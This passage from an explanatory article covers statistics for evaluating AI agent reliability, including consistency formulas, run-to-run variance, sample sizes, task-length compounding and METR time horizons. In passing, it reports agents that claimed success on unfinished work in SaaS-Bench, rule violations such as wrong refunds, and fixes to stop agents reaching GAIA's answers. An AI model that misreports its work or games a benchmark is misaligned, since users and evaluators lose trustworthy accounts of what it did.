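The team then varied the instructions, using GPT-4o to write five new versions of each in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. For the environment test, the team renamed tool parameters and changed date formats while keeping the meaning the same. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the run records for rule violations.

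For the fault test, the software injected a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, into 20% of calls. In the published pseudocode, however, the software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. If the real code works the same way, only about 2% of calls reached the agent as failures, which could partly explain why most models scored close to 1.

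### The corrected consistency formula

Four readers spotted a mistake in the study preprint's formula for outcome consistency. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public table of the results, explains the correction.

If an agent solves a task in four of five runs, $\hat p$ = 0.8. The old formula divided the sample variance of the five results, 0.2, by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is 0.16. Subtracting this ratio, 1.25, from 1 gave −0.25, and the formula raised negative scores to 0. The ratio was above 1 for every task with mixed results, so all these tasks scored 0, whether the agent had succeeded in four of five runs or in two.

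The new formula divides the variance observed in the five runs, 0.16, by 0.25, the largest variance that pass/fail results can have. Subtracting that ratio from 1 gives 0.36, the same as $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2$. Three successes in five give 0.04, and five successes or five failures give 1.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75% in *New Paper*, their post about the preprint. The corrected figures on the tracker run from 55% to 87%, although the set of models has also changed.

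The new score still depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but a few runs often give a lopsided split by chance, so the agent would average 0.2 over five runs and 0.33 over three. Consistency scores from boards with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

Under this formula, an agent can also score well by failing consistently, as some on HAL's pages do. An agent with a 5% chance of succeeding on every task scores 0.81, while one with an 80% chance scores only 0.36. The table compares these two with the two agents from the start of this section, using their true chances rather than estimates.

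| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% | 0.00 |
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.8% | 41.0% | 0.36 |
| 5% chance on every task | 5% | 18.5% | under 0.001% | 0.81 |

Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, and they think this is probably because the models failed those questions every time.

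Outcome consistency is still useful alongside accuracy, because it shows whether the failures fall on the same tasks each time. Someone who wants a single number for dependable success should use pass^k. Another option is the ratio of pass^3 to pass@1, which *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, uses to measure consistency. The ratio is the chance that two more runs of a task will succeed, given that one has succeeded. For the DeepSeek agent on ORAgentBench, it is 55% on the easy tasks and 21% on the hard ones.

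### What the study found

Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where the tools and possible actions are fixed, and hardly at all on GAIA, where agents have to search the open web.

The twelve metrics didn't rise and fall together. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Across runs, agents tended to use the same kinds of action but in a different order. Costs and running times also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

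Most agents handled injected faults and changed data formats well, but some had more trouble when the instructions were reworded. The effect of rewording was larger on GAIA, where reading the question slightly differently can lead an agent to run a different search.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, but agents remained poor at discrimination, the ability to tell which of their own results were wrong. On τ-bench, for most models, keeping only the results with the highest stated confidence worked no better than picking results at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, discrimination hardly improved over time, and in some recent models it got worse. A user therefore can't rely on an unsupervised agent to flag the jobs that need checking.

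Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, after the team closed several ways for agents to access GAIA's answers. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability again improved less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover the models that lead the scoreboards now.

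### Does reliability simply follow from capability?

A separate reliability score is useful while agents are imperfect, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the pair at the start of this section. One objection is that a capable enough agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

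In *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues say that if an agent is right 99% of the time, its rare failures might be tolerable even if nobody can predict them. They argue that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They also acknowledge that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in the preprint continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. Rabanser and colleagues don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

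The team's own data support the objection more than their reply suggests. The six most accurate agents in Princeton's table also have the six highest overall reliability scores. Part of this link comes from the formulas. An agent that always reports 90% confidence gets a Brier-based score of 0.35 if it succeeds 20% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time, even though it is no better at predicting its own failures. Predictability makes up a third of the overall score, so a more accurate agent can look more reliable for this reason alone.

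The reliability scale is also a problem because a weak agent can score high on consistency by failing every time, and high on robustness by doing equally badly under all conditions. Overall reliability therefore starts well above zero and has less room to rise. In the table it runs only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0%, so the slow growth of the overall score is weak evidence that reliability lags behind capability. The separate results on mixed outcomes and poor discrimination are better evidence.

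### Is consistency always good, and how much should it count?

Users don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that can try several routes may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reweight any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. This works well for the action metrics, since an agent can take different routes and still finish the job every time. For the same reason, the standard overall score penalises some agents for harmless flexibility.

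A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, noted that the study weights its parts equally without explaining how a bank, for example, should choose different weights. The reviewer also asked whether some metrics are correlated, in which case the total would count the same property twice. The team acknowledges that its choices are subjective and advises readers to look at the individual metrics. It also chose its metrics before running the experiments, so it couldn't pick the ones that showed slow progress.

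*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the metrics separate. It recommends repeated runs and measures like those from Princeton, but also asks organisations to set minimum scores before testing. This seems better than an average for deciding whether to use an agent, because a good score on cost can't make up for a bad one on rule-breaking.

### How far the results reach

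Rabanser and colleagues list two limitations of the study: it covers only two benchmarks, and it uses only one harness for each. The GAIA runs used HAL's general-purpose harness. When Kapoor and colleagues compared harnesses on coding benchmarks, agents usually scored lower with this one than with specialised harnesses. Another harness might give a quite different reliability profile. The PREreview reviewer adds that developers mainly use retries, fallback plans and human checkpoints to make agents dependable, and the study doesn't test how these affect the scores. The Princeton team plans to repeat the tests with Claude Code and Codex.

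The runs were also short, limited to ten minutes for each GAIA task and five minutes for each τ-bench task, so the study provides no direct evidence about jobs that last for hours.

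## How many runs it takes to tell two models apart

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an unchanged agent's score varies between repeats. The study tested three open models from 2025 in two harnesses, with two settings for each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It repeated every combination ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. One agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. A single pass through the tasks could have produced any score in that range, and a rival agent two points better might have looked worse.

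### Why identical runs differ

A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for each candidate token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output every time, but the Princeton tests showed that it often doesn't.

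The reason is that computers round their intermediate results, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main cause, because the same request ends up in batches of different sizes as server traffic changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch a request joins. The number format matters too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), token probabilities varied several times as much in a coarse 16-bit format as in a finer one.

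These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one is more probable. In an agent, everything that follows then builds on different text. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero that had to add a method to Django, a Python web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with a plan to search for the relevant class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

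Lowering the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between runs but didn't reduce the variation in scores. It also cut one agent's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. Some software gives the same result regardless of the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving programs have begun to adopt it. A scoreboard's operator could use this software for open models but can't impose it on a company's closed endpoint.

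The model is only one source of variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also lists slow or failing tools, rate limits, timeouts and loosely written scoring rules. A language model used as a grader can also give the same work different marks. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), two agents' scores had standard deviations (typical distances from the average) of 1.2 and 0.7 points over three complete repeats. Grading the same saved runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, so the grader alone may account for much of the variation there.

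Scores varied much more on another benchmark graded by a model. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one unchanged set-up on 95 tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the tasks were independent and each had the same 69% chance of success, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, and differences in difficulty between tasks would only lower it. Something such as a faulty tool server may therefore have shifted the scores of whole runs, although 23 runs are too few to be sure.

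### What more runs and more tasks each reduce

A score also depends on which tasks the operator happened to choose. Repeating the runs can't remove this kind of luck. Statisticians separate the two by splitting the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose a board has $M$ tasks, the agent attempts each one $N$ times, and its true chance of solving task $i$ is $p_i$. Then

$$\text{variance of the score}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{MN},\qquad \text{between-task share}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

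where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the chances $p_i$ from task to task, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. The between-task share, also called the intraclass correlation, is 1 for an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and 0 for an agent with an even chance on all of them.

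If an agent averages 50% on 100 tasks with a between-task share of 0.75, one run per task gives its score a standard error of 5 points. This is the standard deviation of the score across repeats with fresh tasks. Unlimited runs on the same tasks would reduce it only to 4.3 points, whereas one run on each of 400 tasks would reduce it to 2.5. If a reader cares only about those 100 tasks, the between-task variance doesn't count toward the standard error, which is then 2.5 points with one run per task and 0.8 with ten.

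A share of 0.75 is realistic for some tests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems and found a median share of 0.74. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bar by only 14%. Each run was a single answer at a low temperature, and agents can vary more. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each GAIA question and found shares from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier ones.

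The share can be a misleading measure of consistency, although Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher share as a sign of a more consistent agent. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every task has a share of zero, because its chance of success doesn't vary between tasks, yet most users would be happy with it.

If tasks cost nothing to write, an operator with a fixed number of runs would do best to spread them over as many tasks as possible. Zhou and colleagues also count the cost of writing and checking new problems. On their test, repeating problems becomes worthwhile once a new one costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model answer. A task that takes a professional days to prepare could easily exceed that ratio, even though an agent run costs far more than a single answer.

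Milletarì and Kundu's framework, published in November 2026, applies this split to runs within a task, tasks within an area of work, and areas within a whole benchmark. It also gives exact error formulas for pass@k and pass^k. In their simulated benchmark of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the agent averages 48%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks understates the standard error, giving 2.5 points. Accounting for which runs share a task gives 7.3 points, and more runs barely reduce it because there are still only 20 tasks.

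The statistical model treats the tasks as a random sample of the work a reader cares about. Scoreboard operators usually choose the tasks deliberately, though, and more runs can't correct for an unrepresentative choice.

### A steady score with unsteady tasks

An average score can stay stable even when the results behind it vary a lot. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that the software company Explyt uses to check its own coding agent. It has 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral simulated user and a bad-tempered one, so every agent gets 32 tests. The main score averages five ratings from a model grader with the pass rate on formal checks, such as running the project's tests.

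Podivilov and colleagues ran one mid-range agent, GLM-5.1 in Explyt's harness, five times. Its main score varied little, averaging 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. The results of the formal checks on individual tests varied much more.

| Formal checks passed, out of five runs | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Sixteen tests, half of the benchmark, passed in some runs and failed in others. They accounted for all the instability in the checks, and a good result on one often offset a bad result on another. Podivilov and colleagues call them a small set, but half the benchmark seems too large a share for that description. These tests are the useful half for developers because they show where the agent is fragile.

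### 584 runs of one task

The flight-delay study used only one task, so it shows run-to-run variation without any variation between tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made their 584 runs in three parts. They first ran six harnesses with six model endpoints, mostly three times per combination. They then ran three of the harnesses with two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, 52 times per combination. Finally, they ran the same three harnesses with the larger GLM-5.3, 52 times each.

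In the second part, the six agents' average AUC scores were within 0.0095 of one another, excluding the few runs that broke the data rules. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent was typically 0.0107, so luck in a single run mattered more than the choice among the six agents.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then checked how often comparing only three runs per agent would give the wrong ranking. For pairs of agents using the same model, they took every possible set of three runs from each agent and compared the averages. The agent with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pair, while a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time.

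To estimate how many runs a fair comparison needs, they used a standard approximation:

$$n=\frac{16\,\text{sd}^2}{\text{gap}^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs of each agent, sd is the standard deviation between runs, and gap is the true difference between the averages. The 16 comes from two conventions, one for calling a difference significant and one for the chance of detecting a real difference. The difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\text{sd}\sqrt{2/n}$. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no real difference. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap must be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors. Setting the gap equal to $2.8\,\text{sd}\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives $2\times2.8^2$, or about 16, times $\text{sd}^2/\text{gap}^2$.

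For the best and worst of the six agents, this is 16 × 0.0107² / 0.0095², or about 20 runs of each. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used unrounded figures, so their results can differ by one run from those calculated with the table's rounded figures.

| Comparison | Gap | sd | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the six agents | 0.0095 | 0.0107 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 0.0104 | 21 |
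| Best and worst harness with GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 0.0104 | 39 |
| Best and worst harness with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 0.0107 | 66 |
| Best and worst harness with GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 0.0104 | 113 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. These counts are somewhat low, because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked the widest gaps after seeing the results. A team planning its own test should calculate the number of runs from the smallest difference that would change its decision.

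The median standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' study was 1.5 points. By the same formula, detecting a gap of 2 points takes 16 × 1.5² / 2², or 9 repeats, and a gap of 1 point takes 36. Each repeat is a pass through all 500 tasks, so 36 repeats means 18,000 runs of each agent, which few boards could afford on long tasks.

The third part of the study shows that the flight-delay task can distinguish good agents from bad ones. Averaged over the three harnesses, GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher than GLM-5.3 Flash, a gap of 7.1 standard errors. But if a team had run each model once, Flash, the smaller model, would still have scored higher 28% of the time.

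These sizes come from one task and may not carry over to others, but large run-to-run variation appears elsewhere. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) made more than 18,000 runs on four tasks from astronomy and genetics. They varied the agent's model size, time limit, reasoning, instructions to check its work, and how much it knew about the task. Even so, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was between runs of the same configuration.

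### Picking a good result is easier than ranking agents

Three runs may be too few to rank two agents, but they help a lot if a team just needs one good piece of work. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated how well a team would score on the hidden flights if it ran an agent several times, threw out any attempt that broke the data rules, and kept the program that did best on the flights the agent was allowed to test on.

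The median score rose from 0.7412 with one attempt to 0.7493 with three and 0.7548 with ten. The extra attempts mainly protected against a bad run. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076.

The gain from three attempts, 0.0081, is larger than the widest gap between harnesses on either model in that part of the study. A team would therefore do better to run any of the three harnesses three times than to use dozens of runs to find the best one. The gain is also close to the 0.0091 from switching to the larger GLM model, which cost about fifteen times as much per run at list prices.

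Ranking two models is harder than picking the best run because ranking compares two averages, both affected by luck, while picking only requires a good way to judge the attempts already made. In this study, the score the agent could see put the runs in almost the same order as the hidden score, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Many jobs have no such check, and a team that can't tell a good report from a bad one gains little from having three. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka devised this selection rule after scoring the runs, so it still needs testing on new ones.

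### Comparing agents task by task

Most boards give every agent the same tasks, which makes comparisons more precise than the agents' separate error bars suggest. Tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for another, so a paired comparison, which subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task, cancels much of the variation between tasks.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for two typical models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

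| Method | Smallest gap that counts as significant |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one run per problem | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, one run per problem | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that repetition barely narrows the error bar on a single model's score. Most of the uncertainty in that score comes from the choice of tasks, which repetition can't reduce. In the difference between two similar models' scores, most of that uncertainty cancels, and Wang finds that what remains is usually mostly run-to-run noise. Repetition reduces that noise, so it helps far more with comparing two models than with measuring either one's score.

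Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on 98 retail tasks. The original scored 64.0% and the trained version 67.9%, each with a standard error of about 4 points, so the two versions look tied when their scores are considered separately. Comparing them task by task reduces the standard error of the 3.9-point gap to only 0.8 points, which is small enough to tell them apart.

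The 0.8 appears to cover only run-to-run noise. If so, the result shows an improvement on these 98 tasks, not on retail work in general. The results for individual tasks are stronger evidence of a general improvement. The trained version did better on 45 tasks and worse on 16, a split that would be very unlikely if the training typically made no difference.

Readers can do a simple version of this with only one run per task if the board publishes results for each task. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails. Suppose that, out of 122 tasks, agent A solves 12 that B fails and B solves 6 that A fails. A leads by 6 tasks, or 4.9 percentage points. The test statistic is $(|12-6|-1)^2/(12+6)$, or about 1.4, well short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so A's lead could easily be luck.

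### What a run of successes can prove

An agent that has never failed is not necessarily one that never will. If its true failure rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-f)^n=0.05,\qquad f=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After five runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 45%, because an agent that fails 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). For large numbers of runs without a failure, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so 300 runs bring it down to about 1%.

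Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual formula for the standard error gives zero when every run succeeds, as if the agent's reliability were certain. Taken alone, each of the 15 AgentLens tests that passed in all five runs could still have a failure rate of up to 45%. An agent would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to support the 99.9% reliability that Rabanser and colleagues want for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

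It also matters how many different tasks the clean runs cover. Suppose an agent attempts 60 tasks five times each and passes all 300 runs. That would be good evidence of a low failure rate on those 60 tasks taken together. But there may be other tasks that the agent always fails, and repeating the first 60 would never reveal them. If the 60 are a random sample of similar work, the agent could still always fail on up to about 5% of that work.

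### Reading error bars and close ranks

What a scoreboard's error bars can be used for depends on which sources of variation they cover. Wang criticises the paper behind Terminal-Bench for intervals that include only run-to-run noise. Such intervals are fine for predicting how an agent would do on the same tasks again, but too narrow for predicting how it will do on a reader's own work. Another common method pools all the runs and treats them as independent. On Zhou and colleagues' problems, this made the error bars about half as wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide as they should be for the same ones.

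Overlapping error bars don't prove that two agents are equal, as the retail tasks showed. Wang points out that one error bar per model can't be right for every comparison, because the uncertainty in a gap depends on how similar the two models' results are. Results for each task are therefore more useful than an error bar.

If a board publishes neither error bars nor results for each task, readers can estimate the error with a rule of thumb from Wang. With one run per task, the standard error of the gap between two agents is usually close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$, where $p$ is the score and $M$ the number of tasks. For the top score of 45.9% on the current Agents' Last Exam board, which has 122 tasks, this is 4.5 points. A gap must be about twice that to be significant, so the leader isn't clearly better than any agent scoring above roughly 37%. On the first Terminal-Bench 3.0 board, which had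 74 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Fable 5 by 0.6 points, less than half of what one task adds to the score.

Models in neighbouring ranks are often too close to separate. In Zhou and colleagues' table of 16 models, this was true of 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs, including the whole top three. All but one of the models could plausibly have placed anywhere within a range of two to four ranks. The top place needs particular caution, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably partly due to luck and is likely to fall a little if the test is repeated.

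## How reliability changes with the length of the task

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can never undo a mistake, it will finish a task of $n$ steps with probability $0.99^n$. That is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500 steps. Cutting the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, use this arithmetic to explain why agents rarely finish long office jobs. Their benchmark has 106 tasks in 23 business applications, which the agent operates through a web browser. One task is to approve an expense claim in one program and record the payment in another. Most tasks take over 100 actions. The grader checks the final state against weighted checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 14 models, earned 43.9% of the available credit but passed every checkpoint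 on only four tasks. Shi and colleagues point out that even a 95% chance of passing each of 12 checkpoints gives only a 54% chance of passing all of them.

Their results don't follow the multiplication closely, though. With an independent 44% chance at each checkpoint, an agent would finish a ten-checkpoint task about once in 3,700 attempts, far less often than the observed four times in 106. Failures must therefore cluster in some tasks. Clustering raises the number of finished tasks, because five mistakes in the same task spoil one task instead of five.

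### What the multiplication leaves out

Agents can recover from errors. If an agent repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, a 1% error rate per step becomes a 0.1% rate of unrepaired errors, and the success rate on the 100-step task goes back up to 90%. But an agent can only repair a mistake it detects, and it also has to check the repair. In the expense task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to enter a bill dated 20 March. At step 124 of 210, its output noted that the bill showed 19 March, and it opened the form to change the date. It never checked whether the change had worked. Its final summary gave the date as 20 March, but the bill still showed 19 March.

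Steps also differ in difficulty. A 37% success rate could come from 100 equally risky steps, or from 99 that never fail and one that fails 63% of the time. In the second case, a developer needs to fix only one step, and adding more easy steps would not lower the success rate.

Differences in difficulty between tasks also affect how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose half of the tasks have a 0.5% failure rate per step and the other half 1.5%. The average is still 1%, but the agent finishes 41% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, and 12% of 300-step tasks instead of 5%. Success falls more slowly because nearly all the successes at longer lengths come from the easier half.

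Finally, an early mistake can cause later steps to fail. In another SaaS-Bench task, Opus 4.6 had to set up a company called Arcturus Digital as a customer in an accounting program. Instead, it created an individual customer named after the company's contact person and attached the invoices and a payment to that record. The program displayed both names beside the expected balance of $55,000, and the agent's output marked the work as successful. The customer record was worth only 1 of the task's 33 points, but four later checks worth another 9 points depended on it. This mistake wasn't the only obstacle, since three other models created the right kind of customer and still failed some of the later checks.

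### How METR measures task length

METR, a Berkeley-based organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. The number of steps is a poor unit for comparing tasks, because one agent may do with a single command what another does with ten. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

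METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. METR then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

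$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{b}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%. If $b$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Stringing short tasks together doesn't make a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its long tasks are closer to debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

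The 50% figure also mixes dependable successes with lucky ones, as with the two agents that each solved half of their tasks. METR examined how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent solved about a third of them every time, about a third never, and the rest some of the time. Human time alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether the agent will succeed on a particular task.

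### Where METR's tasks run out

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists METR's time-horizon estimates for successive models, which rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its modeling, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

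The interval is so wide because METR can't find an agent's limit without tasks that the agent fails, and it has few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts only 19 that take people more than eight hours, and notes that many of the human times for long tasks are guesses rather than measurements. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described its expanded task set as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Metavert gives that model's horizon as at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it as about 4 hours at 80% success. Naam also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, that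 the most powerful available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's internal index of model capability rather than measuring it on tasks of that length.

METR revised its approach on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new task set has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Longer tasks can make the upper end of the scale measurable again, but success is harder to define on open-ended ones.

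The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without treating these times as exact. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the pace of improvement is better established than any one model's horizon.

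### The half-life model

A time horizon covers one success rate, while someone handing over a job may need a much higher one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert between them. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the *hazard rate*. If it is constant, success falls exponentially with length, just as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

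$$p(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

An agent with a half-life of 8 hours succeeds on half of 8-hour tasks, a quarter of 16-hour tasks and an eighth of 24-hour tasks. The task length at which an agent has success rate $q$ is $T_{50}\times\log_2(1/q)$, where $T_{50}$ is its half-life. This agent would therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.6 hours (8 × 0.322), but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 7 minutes or less (8 × 0.0145 hours).

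The model is the compounding calculation with human minutes in place of steps. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* bases it on the idea that a task may consist of many steps, and failing any one of them can end the attempt. Ord found that the model fit METR's data reasonably well with only one number per agent.

Gus Hamilton then tested whether the hazard rate really is constant. He used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last, which adds one number, $k$:

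$$p(t)=2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

When $k=1$, this is the half-life model, in which the hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate falls as tasks get longer if $k$ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. An extra parameter always improves the fit a little, but the estimate of $k$ was significantly below 1 for every language model, usually around 0.6. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that his assumption of a constant rate was probably wrong.

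The table shows how much this changes the example.

| Agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours | Constant hazard ($k=1$) | Falling hazard ($k=0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 99% success | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Task length at 80% success | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 25% | 35% |
| Success on 32-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |

The falling rate makes the agent look better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. The 25-second estimate is uncertain because METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that the logistic curve predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, or about 8 minutes in this example. The data can't settle which prediction is right because METR's tasks provide little information about where an agent's success rate reaches 99%.

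Hamilton's result doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has been working, because METR's data compare success on different tasks, not the early and late stages of one run. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, even if each task had its own constant failure rate. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks of similar length and never solved another third, which suggests that tasks differ greatly in difficulty even when their lengths are similar.

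Human minutes may not measure difficulty evenly either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI systems using 228 tasks and 26 systems, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, the 30-minute tasks would be considerably harder than the 2-minute ones.

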